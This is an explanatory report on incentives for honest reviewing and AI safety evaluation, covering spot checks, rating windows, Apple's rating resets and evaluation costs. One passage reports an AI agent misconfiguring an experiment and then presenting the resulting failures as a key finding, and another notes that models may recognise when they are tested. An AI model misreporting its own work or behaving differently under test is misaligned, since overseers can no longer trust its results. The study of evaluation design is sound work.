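The theorem doesn't show that reviewers will find such a clue or settle on it. According to Gao and colleagues, people reported honestly under peer prediction in some experiments but colluded on uninformative answers in another.

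### Checking a sample instead

A teacher can avoid these problems by grading a few of the essays herself. In the scheme that Gao and colleagues favour, the payer checks each report against a trusted evaluation with probability *p* and rewards the reviewer for matching it. Reviewers whose reports aren't checked get a flat payment. Let *c* be the cost of doing the work, and let *g* be how much more a reviewer can expect to earn, if checked, by doing the work than by using the best easy clue. The reviewer gains by working honestly if *p* × *g* is greater than *c*.

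That condition doesn't depend on what other reviewers do, so a reviewer should be honest even if everyone else is lazy. Gao and colleagues then asked whether a payer could use fewer checks by applying peer prediction to the unchecked reports. They proved that, under fairly natural conditions, adding any of the peer-prediction rules they examined never reduces the number of checks needed and may increase it. When everyone else relies on an easy clue, peer prediction gives each reviewer a reason to do the same, and the checks have to outweigh that incentive too. Two of the three researchers had already used the simpler scheme for peer grading in a large class over three years, and they report that it worked well.

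For example, suppose Dana's $50,000 AI evaluation consists of 100 separate tests that cost $500 each to run. The payer picks one test at random, reruns it and withholds her whole fee if the result is clearly different. If Dana invents 20 of the results, she saves $10,000 but has a 20% chance of losing the fee. If the fee is above $50,000, her expected loss is larger than her savings, however many results she invents. She would need about that much to do the work anyway, and the check costs the payer only $500.

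The comparison with peer prediction is a little unfair, because a report with 100 separate results is much easier to check than a single verdict of "good" or "bad". AI models also give varying answers to the same question, so one rerun could make an honest evaluator look dishonest. A sensible payer would rerun several tests and allow for chance. Gao and colleagues also assume that the rewards, such as grades or badges, cost the payer nothing, which isn't true of evaluators' fees.

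### Evaluators who need the developer's goodwill

Specialist AI evaluators return to the same few developers for early access to each new model, and their names are on their reports, whereas an Airbnb guest may never meet the host again. In Filippas and colleagues' model of rating inflation, ratings rise most where the rated party has the most power over the rater. This suggests that the pressure to rate favorably should be stronger for these evaluators than for guests, and weakest for outsiders who need only an ordinary account.

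Paying evaluators to agree with each other would be an expensive way to counter that pressure. Suppose a developer's goodwill is worth $200,000 to Dana, and she would lose it by reporting "bad". A false "good" would lower her chance of agreeing with an honest Eli from 68% to 32%, so the payment for agreeing would have to be about $556,000 higher than the payment for disagreeing to keep her honest ($200,000 ÷ (0.68 − 0.32)). If Eli depends on the same developer, Dana will expect him to report "good" too, and the payment would encourage her to soften her report. Evaluators also seldom repeat each other's tests, so there would often be no second report to compare with hers.

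The prediction for AI reports is therefore that **evaluators who need a developer's goodwill for access will tend to soften their findings, and that rerunning a sample of their tests will do more to keep them honest than rewarding them for agreeing with each other**. This prediction rests on theory and on the behaviour of guests, buyers and employers, who had much less at stake and usually no professional reputation for rigour to protect. If readers caught an evaluator hiding a serious fault, the damage to its reputation could be worse than losing access.

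Researchers could test the first half of the prediction as Filippas and colleagues did, by comparing what evaluators say privately about a model with what they publish. They could also compare evaluators who have special access with outsiders who tested the same snapshot.

Reruns would catch invented or altered results, but not gentle tests or mild descriptions of worrying results. If payers check only the numbers, evaluators under pressure may soften their tests and wording instead. eBay's rule change suggests reducing the pressure itself, for example by having developers promise access to the next model whatever the evaluators find. Current practice can be nearly the opposite. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

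## How do platforms stop old ratings from misleading people?

An honest rating can mislead people after the product changes. Suppose a restaurant loses its chef in March. Its glowing January reviews were true when customers wrote them, but people choosing where to eat in June will still read them. The platform could drop the old reviews, but then the score would depend on the few reviews written since March, and one customer's bad night could skew it.

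### How far back a score should look

Apps change more often than restaurants do, yet many app stores combined every rating an app had ever received into one score, as Mojica Ruiz, Nagappan and colleagues point out in *An Examination of the Current Rating System used in Mobile App Stores* (2016). Suppose a bad update breaks an app that has 10,000 ratings averaging 4.5 stars, and the next 500 ratings average two stars. The lifetime score falls only to 4.38, which few shoppers would notice.

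The simplest remedy is a rating window, which counts only recent reviews towards the displayed score. eBay's percentage of positive feedback covers the last 12 months, and Steam shows a label for a game's reviews from the last 30 days beside the label for all its reviews.

Choosing the window means balancing the random error in individual reviews against the error from outdated ones. Suppose a typical review is one star away from the product's true quality, and that quality changes by about a tenth of a star, up or down, between reviews. The table gives the typical size of each error in stars. The total is less than the sum of the two because they sometimes cancel out.

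| Reviews in the window | Error from noisy reviews | Error from old reviews | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 17 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The best window here is 17 reviews. A platform that averaged the last hundred would do worse than one that averaged the last five.

Some platforms let each review count for less as it gets older. This avoids the somewhat arbitrary cutoff of a window of the seventeen newest reviews, which counts the seventeenth fully and the eighteenth not at all. In April 2020 Shopify, which provides software for online shops, switched its app store from a historical average to a weighted average that favours recent ratings, according to its *Update to how app ratings are calculated* (2020).

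### The best weight for the newest review

If quality drifts at random, there is an exact answer to how much the newest review should count. Let *w* be its weight, so that after each review the platform computes

new score = (1 − *w*) × old score + *w* × newest review.

The best *w* depends on how fast the product changes compared with how noisy its reviews are. Let *s* be the variance (average squared deviation from the mean) of the drift between two reviews, divided by the variance of the noise in one review. In the example above, *s* is 0.1² ÷ 1² = 0.01.

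To find *w*, we can use units in which one review has an error variance of 1. The old score has an error variance of *A* just before a review arrives. The best mixture of two independent estimates gives more weight to the more accurate one, and here the newest review should get a weight of *w* = *A*/(*A* + 1). The mixture's error variance is also *A*/(*A* + 1), so after each review the score's error variance equals *w*.

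Before the next review arrives, the product drifts, which adds *s* to the error. *A* is therefore *w* + *s*. Once the platform has collected many reviews, the best weight settles down to the same value each time, so

*w* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *s* + 1).

Multiplying out gives *w*² + *sw* − *s* = 0, and the positive solution is

*w* = (√(*s*² + 4*s*) − *s*)/2.

At *s* = 0.01, the newest review should get a weight of 0.095, and a review's weight halves roughly every seven reviews after that. At *s* = 1, where quality typically moves as much between reviews as reviewers err, the weight is 0.618 and the newest two reviews make up 85% of the score. (Engineers will recognise this as the steady state of a Kalman filter, a standard way of tracking something that moves.)

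The best possible weights are only slightly more accurate than a well-chosen window. Their typical error is √*w*, which is 0.31 stars at *s* = 0.01, compared with 0.33 for the 17-review window. How often people review matters much more. Suppose two restaurants change equally fast, but one gets a hundred reviews a month and the other gets one. The quiet restaurant has a hundred times as long to drift between reviews, so if *s* is 0.01 for the busy one, it is 1 for the quiet one. The typical error in the quiet restaurant's rating is then 0.79 stars, even with the best possible weights.

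Real reviewers also don't fit the formula's assumptions. Some are harsher or more careful than others, and some echo the reviews they have just read. In *Aggregation of Consumer Ratings*, Dai, Jin and colleagues (2018) built a statistical model of Yelp reviews that accounts for these differences and for changes in the restaurants over time, and used it to compute an adjusted score for each restaurant. In a 2012 working paper, they reported that the plain average differed from the adjusted score by more than 0.15 stars for about a quarter of restaurants, and by more than 0.25 stars for 8–10%. Much of the adjusted score's improvement over the plain average came from responding faster when a restaurant changed.

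Those gaps are modest, given that Yelp rounded its scores to the nearest half star. The adjusted scores are also only as accurate as the model that produced them, and nobody has a record of each restaurant's true quality to check them against.

### When each version has one review or none

Weighting can't help much when versions of a product differ a lot and each gets only one review. Suppose a platform knew the old version's quality exactly. Its uncertainty about the new version would still have variance *s*, the variance of the change between versions. If a single review has an error variance of 1, one review of the new version would reduce that uncertainty to *s*/(*s* + 1) at best. When *s* is 100, this is 0.99, almost the same as the error variance of the review alone. The best score is then practically the latest review, since the platform has no other review of that version to average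 it with.

If nobody has reviewed the new version, the error variance is at least *s*, however the platform weights the old reviews. Counting last month's review twice as much as last year's can't bring it below *s*, because both reviews describe versions that customers can no longer get.

Evaluators seldom repeat each other's AI tests, so there are usually too few results for each test to average. A better averaging method would therefore change almost nothing for readers.

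Old results are still useful when *s* is small, which may often be the case for apps. *Most updates to mobile apps don't make a noticeable difference* (2016), a summary of University College London research, reports that most updates had no significant effect on an app's ratings. AI models can change much more between versions, as OpenAI's jump on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

The formula also assumes that the platform can't tell when a product has changed. An app store can, because developers submit each new version to it. It could therefore keep most of the old ratings after a small fix and discount them heavily after a redesign.

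### Why a long memory can make sellers lazy

Quality also depends on how hard sellers try, and the way a platform treats old ratings affects their effort. If a seller has a thousand good ratings and every rating counts equally forever, one bad rating hardly moves the score, so the seller has less reason to keep trying.

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved a general result about this problem. In their model, buyers see only imperfect signs of what a seller did, and the seller would prefer to cut corners if reputation didn't matter. Once buyers are almost certain that the seller is reliable, they put a bad result down to bad luck. Cutting corners then does little harm to the seller's reputation, so the seller does it. The good reputation can last a long time, but it eventually ends because buyers learn what kind of seller they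 are dealing with.

A platform can keep old ratings from misleading buyers by showing them less information. In *Sustainable Reputations with Rating Systems*, Ekmekci (2011) studied a platform that sees the seller's whole history but shows buyers only one of a limited number of ratings. Buyers then never become so certain about the seller that bad results no longer affect their opinion. With a suitable set of ratings, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always has a reason to protect its reputation.

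But dropping old records can also tempt sellers to misbehave. In *Limited Records and Reputation Bubbles* (2014), Liu and Skrzypacz model buyers who see only a seller's most recent actions. An opportunistic seller behaves well until its past bad behaviour is out of view, exploits the trust that its clean record brings, and then repeats the cycle.

Aperjis and Johari (2010), in *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces*, modelled sellers who can earn more today by misdescribing their goods but risk a bad rating. In their model, longer rating windows tend to make patient sellers more honest but high-quality sellers less honest.

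Two simple cases show how both effects could arise. Suppose buyers pay extra only if a seller has no complaints in the window. If the window covers ten sales, one complaint costs the seller that premium on the next ten sales, and if it covers a hundred, on the next hundred. A seller who expects to be in business for years cares about the premium on all hundred sales, but one who needs cash this week doesn't.

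Suppose buyers look at the share of good ratings instead. One complaint lowers a perfect score to 90% with the short window, but only to 99% with the long one. With the long window, a seller with many good ratings can therefore hide an occasional lie more easily. Some sellers may be tempted to lie under a window that keeps others honest. Giving older ratings less weight has the same problem.

### Apple's rating resets

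Apple had an unusually strict policy on old ratings. For nine years from the App Store's launch in July 2008, it removed an app's displayed score every time the app was updated. The page then showed "No Ratings" until five people had rated the new version, so shoppers could be sure that any score they saw described the version they were about to download.

Developers hated that the App Store reset an app's rating with each update. In 2014, the developer Wil Shipley wrote that he was "scared out of my head" that the first two or three reviewers of his latest version wouldn't like it. In June 2017, Apple announced that developers would soon be able to choose whether an update reset the rating. Philip Schiller, who ran the App Store, said that making developers choose between fixing bugs and keeping a high rating was "kind of stupid". The new rule took effect on 19 September 2017, when Apple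 released iOS 11 for the iPhone.

*Platform Design and Innovation Incentives* (Leyden, 2021) used this change to measure whether the resets had discouraged updates. The data contain almost 1.5 million records, one per app per week, from the year before the change and the year after. To leave out abandoned apps and hobby projects, Leyden kept only apps that had spent a reasonable amount of time in the top 200 of one of Apple's category rankings.

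Leyden then estimated how an app's rating at the start of a week affected the chance that its developer would update it that week. The analysis compares each app with itself over time and accounts for anything that affected all apps in a category in the same week. Developers of highly rated apps should have had the most to lose from a reset, so if resets discouraged updates, those developers should have changed their behaviour most when the old rule ended.

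The link between high ratings and less frequent updates weakened under the new rule. Each extra star went with a 1.65-percentage-point lower chance of an update in a given week under the old rule, but only a 0.58-point lower chance under the new one. Highly rated apps still got fewer updates, perhaps because there was less to fix. *When to Be Agile* (2021) models customer ratings as feedback that developers use to decide when to release new versions.

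Leyden multiplies this by the average rating of about four stars and gets a rise in weekly updating of about 4.3 percentage points from 12.7% before the change, an increase of about a third. (The working paper mistakenly gives the rise as "0.043 percentage point", but 0.043 is the proportion.) An average app would be updated every six weeks instead of every two months. In a July 2025 summary of the journal version, Leyden puts the increase at about 35%.

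The estimate of a third comes from multiplying the slope by four stars, which assumes that the new rule doesn't affect an app with zero stars. But an app with any ratings has at least one star. If shoppers instead think as well of an unrated app as of a three-star one, a reset neither helps nor hurts at three stars, and the same slope gives a four-star app a rise of only 1.1 percentage points. The share of apps updated in an average week actually rose from 12.7% to 13.5%, but that comparison is also crude because other things changed at the same time, including the App Store's design. The evidence is strong that developers of highly rated apps began to update more compared with developers of poorly rated ones, but weaker on how much updating rose overall.

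The timing supports Leyden's explanation. Tracked month by month, the relationship between ratings and updates shifted as soon as the new rule took effect and stayed that way. Developers had known about the rule since June, so some might have held back updates over the summer and released them in September. But the main result hardly changed when Leyden left out the period from the announcement to the end of September.

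### Which developers the resets affected most

Leyden expected a reset to hurt two groups of apps less than others. The first was the quarter with the best download rankings, because an app like Microsoft Word can find customers without a good App Store score, though a niche word processor might need one. The second was the quarter that received the most new reviews per week, because those apps could rebuild a score within hours. The table shows how much the slope changed for each group when the forced resets ended. A coefficient of 0.01 means one percentage point per star.

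| Apps | All weeks | Without summer 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Large penalty (lower download rankings) | 0.0115 | 0.0120 |
| Small penalty (best download rankings) | 0.0041 | 0.0045 |
| Long penalty (new reviews arrive slowly) | 0.0082 | 0.0085 |
| Short penalty (new reviews arrive quickly) | 0.0077 | 0.0084 |

The size of the penalty clearly mattered, as apps that probably depended more on their score responded nearly three times as strongly. The evidence that its length mattered is fragile. The difference in response between apps with long-lasting and short-lasting penalties is tiny in the main analysis and disappears when the summer of 2017 is excluded, although it is much larger in a sample of higher-ranked apps. In a 2025 summary, Leyden still says that apps with long-lasting penalties responded more, but the working paper supports this only weakly.

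The resets may have delayed updates instead of preventing them. Since small and large updates both reset the score, a developer might save up small fixes and release them with the next big feature. If so, small updates should make up a larger share of the total once the resets stop. Their share did rise when Leyden sorted updates by version number (12.1 to 12.2 is minor, 12.1 to 13.0 is major). But when Leyden sorted them using the developers' release notes, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The resets may therefore have prevented some updates, but the working paper can't show how many.

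It is also unclear how much users lost. Leyden's 2025 summary reports that average ratings and the number of new ratings both rose after the change, which suggests that the apps got better. But if most updates make no noticeable difference, as the researchers at University College London found, then losing some of them may not matter much. Apple's resets may also have helped new firms enter the market. Leyden cites work by the economist Nikhil Vellodi, who showed that suppressing the ratings of top firms could have this effect.

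### Who gains from a clean slate

A developer whose app has a terrible score may prefer to have no score. Leyden cites a study by Jabr and colleagues, who found that poorly rated apps gained demand after resets while highly rated apps lost it. The old rule may therefore have encouraged developers of poorly rated apps to release pointless updates. Leyden couldn't test this because after September 2017 those developers could still reset their scores whenever they released an update.

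Developers also tend to update when an app is doing badly, when they have the least to lose from a ratings reset. In *Updates Management in Mobile Applications*, Comino, Manenti and Mariuzzo (2018) developed a model that predicts this and tested it on the top 1,000 apps in five European countries. They estimate that an update raised an app's download growth by 26% in Apple's store, with a smaller effect in Google's. They attribute part of the difference to the apps and developers themselves, so comparing the two stores can't isolate the effect of resets.

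*The app updating conundrum* (Gutt, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) found that an update's effect on an app's later performance depended on whether it added features or was maintenance, and on whether the developer chose to make it or Apple's platform drove it. A developer whose app needs a fix to keep working on a new iPhone has no real choice about when to update, so a forced ratings reset penalizes the developer for a change Apple made.

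Apple now tells shoppers when a developer has recently reset an app's summary rating. According to Apple's *Reset an app summary rating*, the notice stays on the app's page until enough people have rated the new version. The reset applies worldwide, removes the score but not the written reviews, and can't be undone once the developer releases the version. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises developers to use the feature "sparingly". Shoppers who see the notice can reasonably suspect that the old score was poor, which should make a reset less attractive to developers who want to hide a bad score.

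Most developers seem to keep their scores. Apps had no displayed score in 30.3% of weekly records before the change and in 6.7% afterwards. Shoppers now see a score much more often, but it may describe an older version. The German site Apfelpatient reported on an analysis posted to Reddit in 2026, which covered 114 iPhone apps with at least 30 recent written reviews. For more than half of the apps, the average of those reviews differed from the displayed score by more than one star. This is weak evidence of outdated scores, because the displayed score also includes ratings without written reviews, and unhappy customers may be more likely to write.

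### What this predicts for AI evaluation reports

An AI developer would face something like Apple's old rule if customers or regulators ignored an evaluation report after any declared change to the system, or demanded a full new evaluation each time. The prediction is that developers would then change their systems less or declare fewer of the changes.

Leyden's study supports only the first half. App developers couldn't hide an update from Apple, because every new version had to go through the App Store. AI developers run their models on servers they control, so they can update them without telling anyone.

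Suppose a safety fix is worth $150,000 to a developer, but declaring it would require a $200,000 evaluation. If hiding the change has an expected cost of $50,000 in lost trust and possible penalties, the developer's best option is to make the fix quietly. If stricter monitoring raises that expected cost to $300,000, the developer's best option is to skip the fix, which would leave users with a less safe system. If declaring the fix required only a $10,000 retest of the parts it affects, the developer would make the fix and declare it.

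The effect should be strongest for small improvements. A company won't cancel a new flagship model to save $200,000, but it might well put off a minor change to a safety filter. Developers with secure demand may respond less, as the apps with the best download rankings did. A developer with an embarrassing report might welcome a rule that wiped the record, since it could erase the report by releasing a trivial new version.

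A cheaper alternative is to keep the old results on display, labelled with the version they describe, and to retest more after larger changes. Someone would still have to judge the size of each change, and developers' own labels are unreliable. About two-fifths of the app updates with minor version numbers in Leyden's data added features or content, according to the developers' own release notes, and those developers had nothing to gain by calling them minor. An AI developer would have a strong reason to call an update minor if that avoided a $200,000 evaluation. A small set of tests that runs after every change, whatever the developer calls it, would be harder to avoid.

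## What does an independent AI safety evaluation cost?

The AI examples so far have used invented prices, such as $200,000 for a full evaluation and $10,000 for a retest. Real evaluations range from reruns of public benchmarks, which can cost a few hundred dollars, to laboratory trials, which may cost $1 million or more. Evaluators pay for computing and experts' time. Some also need special access to the model, and many take on some legal risk. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports disclose little about the evaluators' resources, so only the computing has well-documented prices.

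### Computing

Most published prices come from tests of agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps. Few of these are safety tests, but a safety test of an agent runs in much the same way and should need a similar amount of computing.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives prices from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks. Running one agent on the leaderboard's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, cost a median of $163. Running one agent on eight benchmarks cost roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the price of one pass through the full SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars for recent models, and through a related benchmark with images at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.

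The price depends heavily on which agent the evaluator tests. On the leaderboard, a single SWE-bench task cost from $0.08 to $32. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes another comparison where some agent setups cost 33 times as much as others on identical tasks. It gives the leaderboard's total cost as about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, or less than $2 per attempt.

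Some published evaluation costs are far too high because they leave out prompt caching, a discount AI companies give on text that a model has recently processed. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated one run with a published cost of $489.29 and got $41.76 after applying the discount.

The total cost of benchmarking is rising even though the cost of using models is falling, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). One reason is probably that newer models write much more before they answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens (fragments of words) over nine sets of tests, almost four times as many as the median model, as reported in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, that output alone would cost $11,000.

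### Experts' time

The expert ratings for the benchmark in *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, took about 90 researcher-hours, going by the schedule in the paper. The benchmark measures whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals, with four researchers rating each one. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues discarded the less clear-cut judgments, which left 92 comparisons, so each one took about an hour of expert time. At $100 an hour, the ratings would cost $9,000.

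In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get around a model's safeguards or make it do something dangerous. Published prices are scarce, but the time evaluators get with a model gives a rough idea of the cost. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5. If five specialists worked full-time for three weeks at $150 an hour, their 600 hours would cost $90,000, not including computing.

### Access and legal risk

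Developers rarely set a price for special access, and many evaluators couldn't get it however much they paid. Access can also come with conditions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR accepted a non-disclosure agreement and a requirement that its text be approved. An evaluator without special access can still test the public version, but will learn less about what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards.

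Most large developers' terms of service could restrict benchmarking to some degree, so an evaluation may carry legal risk. The expected cost of that risk is the chance of a dispute multiplied by the loss it would cause. For example, a 1% chance of losing $200,000 has an expected cost of $2,000. That would hardly matter to a team with a $90,000 budget, but it is more than ten times the median computing bill for the 50-task SWE-bench run. Legal risk may therefore discourage cheap evaluations by individuals more than expensive ones by organisations with lawyers.

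### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most expensive evaluations are controlled trials with human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Biology benchmarks mostly consist of written questions, so they can't show whether someone who reads a good answer can carry it out in the lab.

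Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Over eight weeks, everyone worked alone on five tasks, including growing human cells and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease. They got safety training but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

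Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped people finish. AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, though chance could explain the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

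The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours between them. Hong and colleagues paid them by the hour, which would come to about $450,000 at a guessed rate of $20. The trial also needed a secure laboratory for eight weeks, cells and reagents, DNA sequencing, staff and an ethics review. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio. Both had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

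Even this trial was too small. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 600 participants, and paying them at the same rate would cost about $1.8 million.

The trial was also becoming outdated while it ran. Participants began on 26 June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then Google had released Gemini 3, OpenAI GPT-5.2 and Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6.

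This matters because the models' own mistakes caused some of the failures. When participants tried to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems specialised for biology make significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis, and they advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models used by beginners, but much weaker evidence about the models on sale when it came out.

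### What a refresh can reuse

A first evaluation includes a lot of work that nobody has to repeat. The shared software described in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) cut evaluation time from weeks to hours, and it can run each new model the same way. The 90 hours of ratings behind TASTE produced an answer key, so the only expense in testing another model on it is computing.

A second biology trial could reuse the first one's tasks and lessons. For instance, Hong and colleagues loosened a requirement on the second day because so few participants could measure liquids accurately enough to move on. They had also badly overestimated how many beginners would succeed without AI, and now have a rough figure.

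The evaluator has to redo, at least in part, anything that depends on the model's behaviour. Reynolds argues that a result for the old model supports a claim about the new one only if separate evidence links them. A partial rerun can supply that evidence, but comparing averages isn't enough. If the old model resists half of all attacks and the new one resists the other half, the average stays the same even though different attacks now succeed. Reynolds shows how an average can erase differences that a later claim depends on, so an evaluator who expects to do a refresh should keep the result of every task.

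Evaluators can make reruns cheaper by running fewer tasks, which *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studies, or by stopping an agent once its outcome is predictable, as *EarlyEval* does. Both approaches try to preserve the results used to compare agents, such as their ranking. But safety evaluators often look for rare behavior. If a model does something dangerous on only one of 100 tasks, a random sample of 20 of those tasks will miss it 80% of the time.

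Red-teamers can replay their old attacks automatically, but the developer may have fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploited, so specialists still have to look for new ones. If a third of the work in the $90,000 example can be reused, the refresh costs $60,000.

In the biology trial, the internet group never used the models, so a second trial could in principle recruit only an AI group and compare it with the old internet group. At $20 an hour, this would reduce the total pay for participants to about $230,000. But participants would no longer be randomly assigned to the two groups. If the new recruits happened to be better with their hands, the comparison would make the new model look more dangerous than it is.

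### Whether AI makes evaluation cheaper

Software already runs most benchmark tests with little human help, but experts still spend time designing tests, checking that they worked and interpreting the results. The expensive evaluations would become cheap only if automation took over much of that work.

One encouraging result comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents looked for ways to train models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. The agents' best methods did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Public benchmarks already measured these behaviours, so the agents could check the score after each attempt and try again.

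Models did worse when the research group Epoch AI gave them its own staff's work and graded them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in an October round met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try.

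One of the mistakes would be serious in a safety evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An automated evaluator that made the same mistake when testing for dangerous abilities could declare a model safe because the model had run out of space to answer.

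The problem persists with newer models. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. That standard is demanding, though, and work that falls short of it can still save an expert time.

Models also do badly at judging which safety research is worth doing. The best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experienced researchers. The other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had also used little effort. The researchers also hardly agreed with each other before Baig and colleagues selected the clearer judgments. The benchmark may therefore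 understate how well researchers and models could judge with more time, but it is no reason to let a model decide alone what to test.

Models that recognise when they are being tested also make results harder to interpret, however cheap the tests become.

AI should therefore lower the cost of reruns more than the cost of expert work. Suppose AI does 400 of the red team's 600 hours of work, and the specialists need 100 hours to check it. The team still has to pay for 300 hours, or $45,000.

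### Where volunteering stops

A self-interested team will run an evaluation only if it gains more than it spends. The invented team from earlier gained $20,000 from its test, but a repeat probably brings less recognition, so suppose it is worth $2,000. The table compares those two figures with the costs above. The first two rows leave out the evaluator's own time, and the last two depend on the assumed hourly rates.

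| Evaluation | First time | Repeat for a new version | Would the team volunteer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One public benchmark | About $160 to $2,200 | About the same | Yes, and usually for repeats too |
| A suite of agent tests | About $800 to $11,000 | About the same, or less with fewer tasks | Yes, but repeats only for cheaper models |
| Expert red-teaming | About $90,000 | About $60,000 | No |
| Controlled trial with people | At least $450,000 | At least $230,000 | No |

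On these figures, a volunteer might plausibly run a suite of agent tests as a first evaluation, but not expert red-teaming. Volunteers would plausibly repeat only the less expensive agent tests. A model that changes as often as DeepSeek's would need about six repeats a year, which could cost a volunteer $66,000 for an expensive suite. The prediction is that **volunteers can keep simple benchmark scores fairly current, but expert red-teaming and human trials will be repeated only if someone pays for them or requires them**.

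The exact dividing line depends on the guess of $20,000, but the conclusion mostly doesn't. The benefit would have to be more than four times as large to cover the red-teaming, and more than twenty times as large to cover the trial participants' pay. A bank or a hospital might gain that much from a test that prevents a costly mistake, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

Splitting the 600 hours of red-teaming among a hundred specialists could help, since each would give six hours, less than the roughly nine that each TASTE researcher spent on ratings. But someone would have to find the specialists, get the developer to give them all access and combine their findings into one report, which is too much work for most volunteers.

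## Do unpaid experts keep demanding work up to date in other fields?

Given the cost figures above, a self-interested team wouldn't repeat an expensive AI evaluation for free. But experts in other fields do a lot of demanding work for little or no pay. Academics referee each other's papers, and doctors spend months summarising medical trials. The evidence from these fields is mixed, and varies with whether the experts are starting a piece of work or maintaining it.

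### Refereeing journal articles

Before an academic journal publishes an article, its editor asks a few specialists, called referees, to read the manuscript and report on it. This takes hours, and most journals pay nothing. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, tested ways to speed up these reports in an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. They randomly gave some referees the usual six weeks to report and others four weeks. A third group had four weeks and was offered $100 for meeting the deadline. A fourth group was told that the journal would publicly post how long each referee took.

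The median referee took 48 days with the six-week deadline, 36 with the four-week deadline, and 28 with the four-week deadline and the $100 payment. Public posting made reviews only two or three days faster overall. It worked best on tenured professors, who responded less than others to deadlines and cash.

None of this had much effect on how many people agreed to referee, how good their reports were or how quickly they refereed for other journals. When the payments stopped, the referees who had received them were no slower than those who had only had the four-week deadline, so in this case paying people didn't make them less willing to work for free.

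The $100 was much less than a wage, though. If a report takes six hours and an economist's time is worth $100 an hour, the payment covers a sixth of the value of that time. The journal already had people who were willing to write reports, and the money changed when they wrote them. The experiment is good evidence that deadlines and small payments make willing experts more punctual, but it is weak evidence on whether they would bring in experts who weren't willing.

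Referees also rarely keep anything up to date. The main exception is when an author revises a manuscript and the editor sends it back to the same referees. They already know the paper and mostly have to check whether the author has dealt with their objections, so the second report takes less work than the first. This is a lot like updating an AI evaluation, except that it ends when the journal accepts or rejects the article, and nobody asks the referees to check ten years later whether the article is still right.

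### Economists on Wikipedia

Most Wikipedia volunteers are enthusiasts, not specialists, so some of its articles are inaccurate or out of date. In *Motivating Experts to Contribute to Digital Public Goods*, Chen, Farzan and colleagues (2020) tested whether academics would help. Between May and December 2016, they emailed 3,974 economists and asked each to spend 10 to 20 minutes commenting on a few articles in their own field.

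The emails varied at random in two ways. All of them said that an average Wikipedia article gets 426 views a month, and half also promised that the economist would comment on articles with more than 1,000. A third of the emails offered no personal benefit, a third hinted that the articles might cite the economist's own work, and the rest added that Wikipedia would publicly acknowledge the help.

The researchers made the task about as easy as they could. Economists typed their comments into a box beside the article, and software posted them on the article's discussion page. Anyone who didn't reply to the first email got up to four reminders.

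Even so, of the 1,603 economists who agreed to give 10 or 20 minutes of their time, only 512 (about a third) commented on any article.

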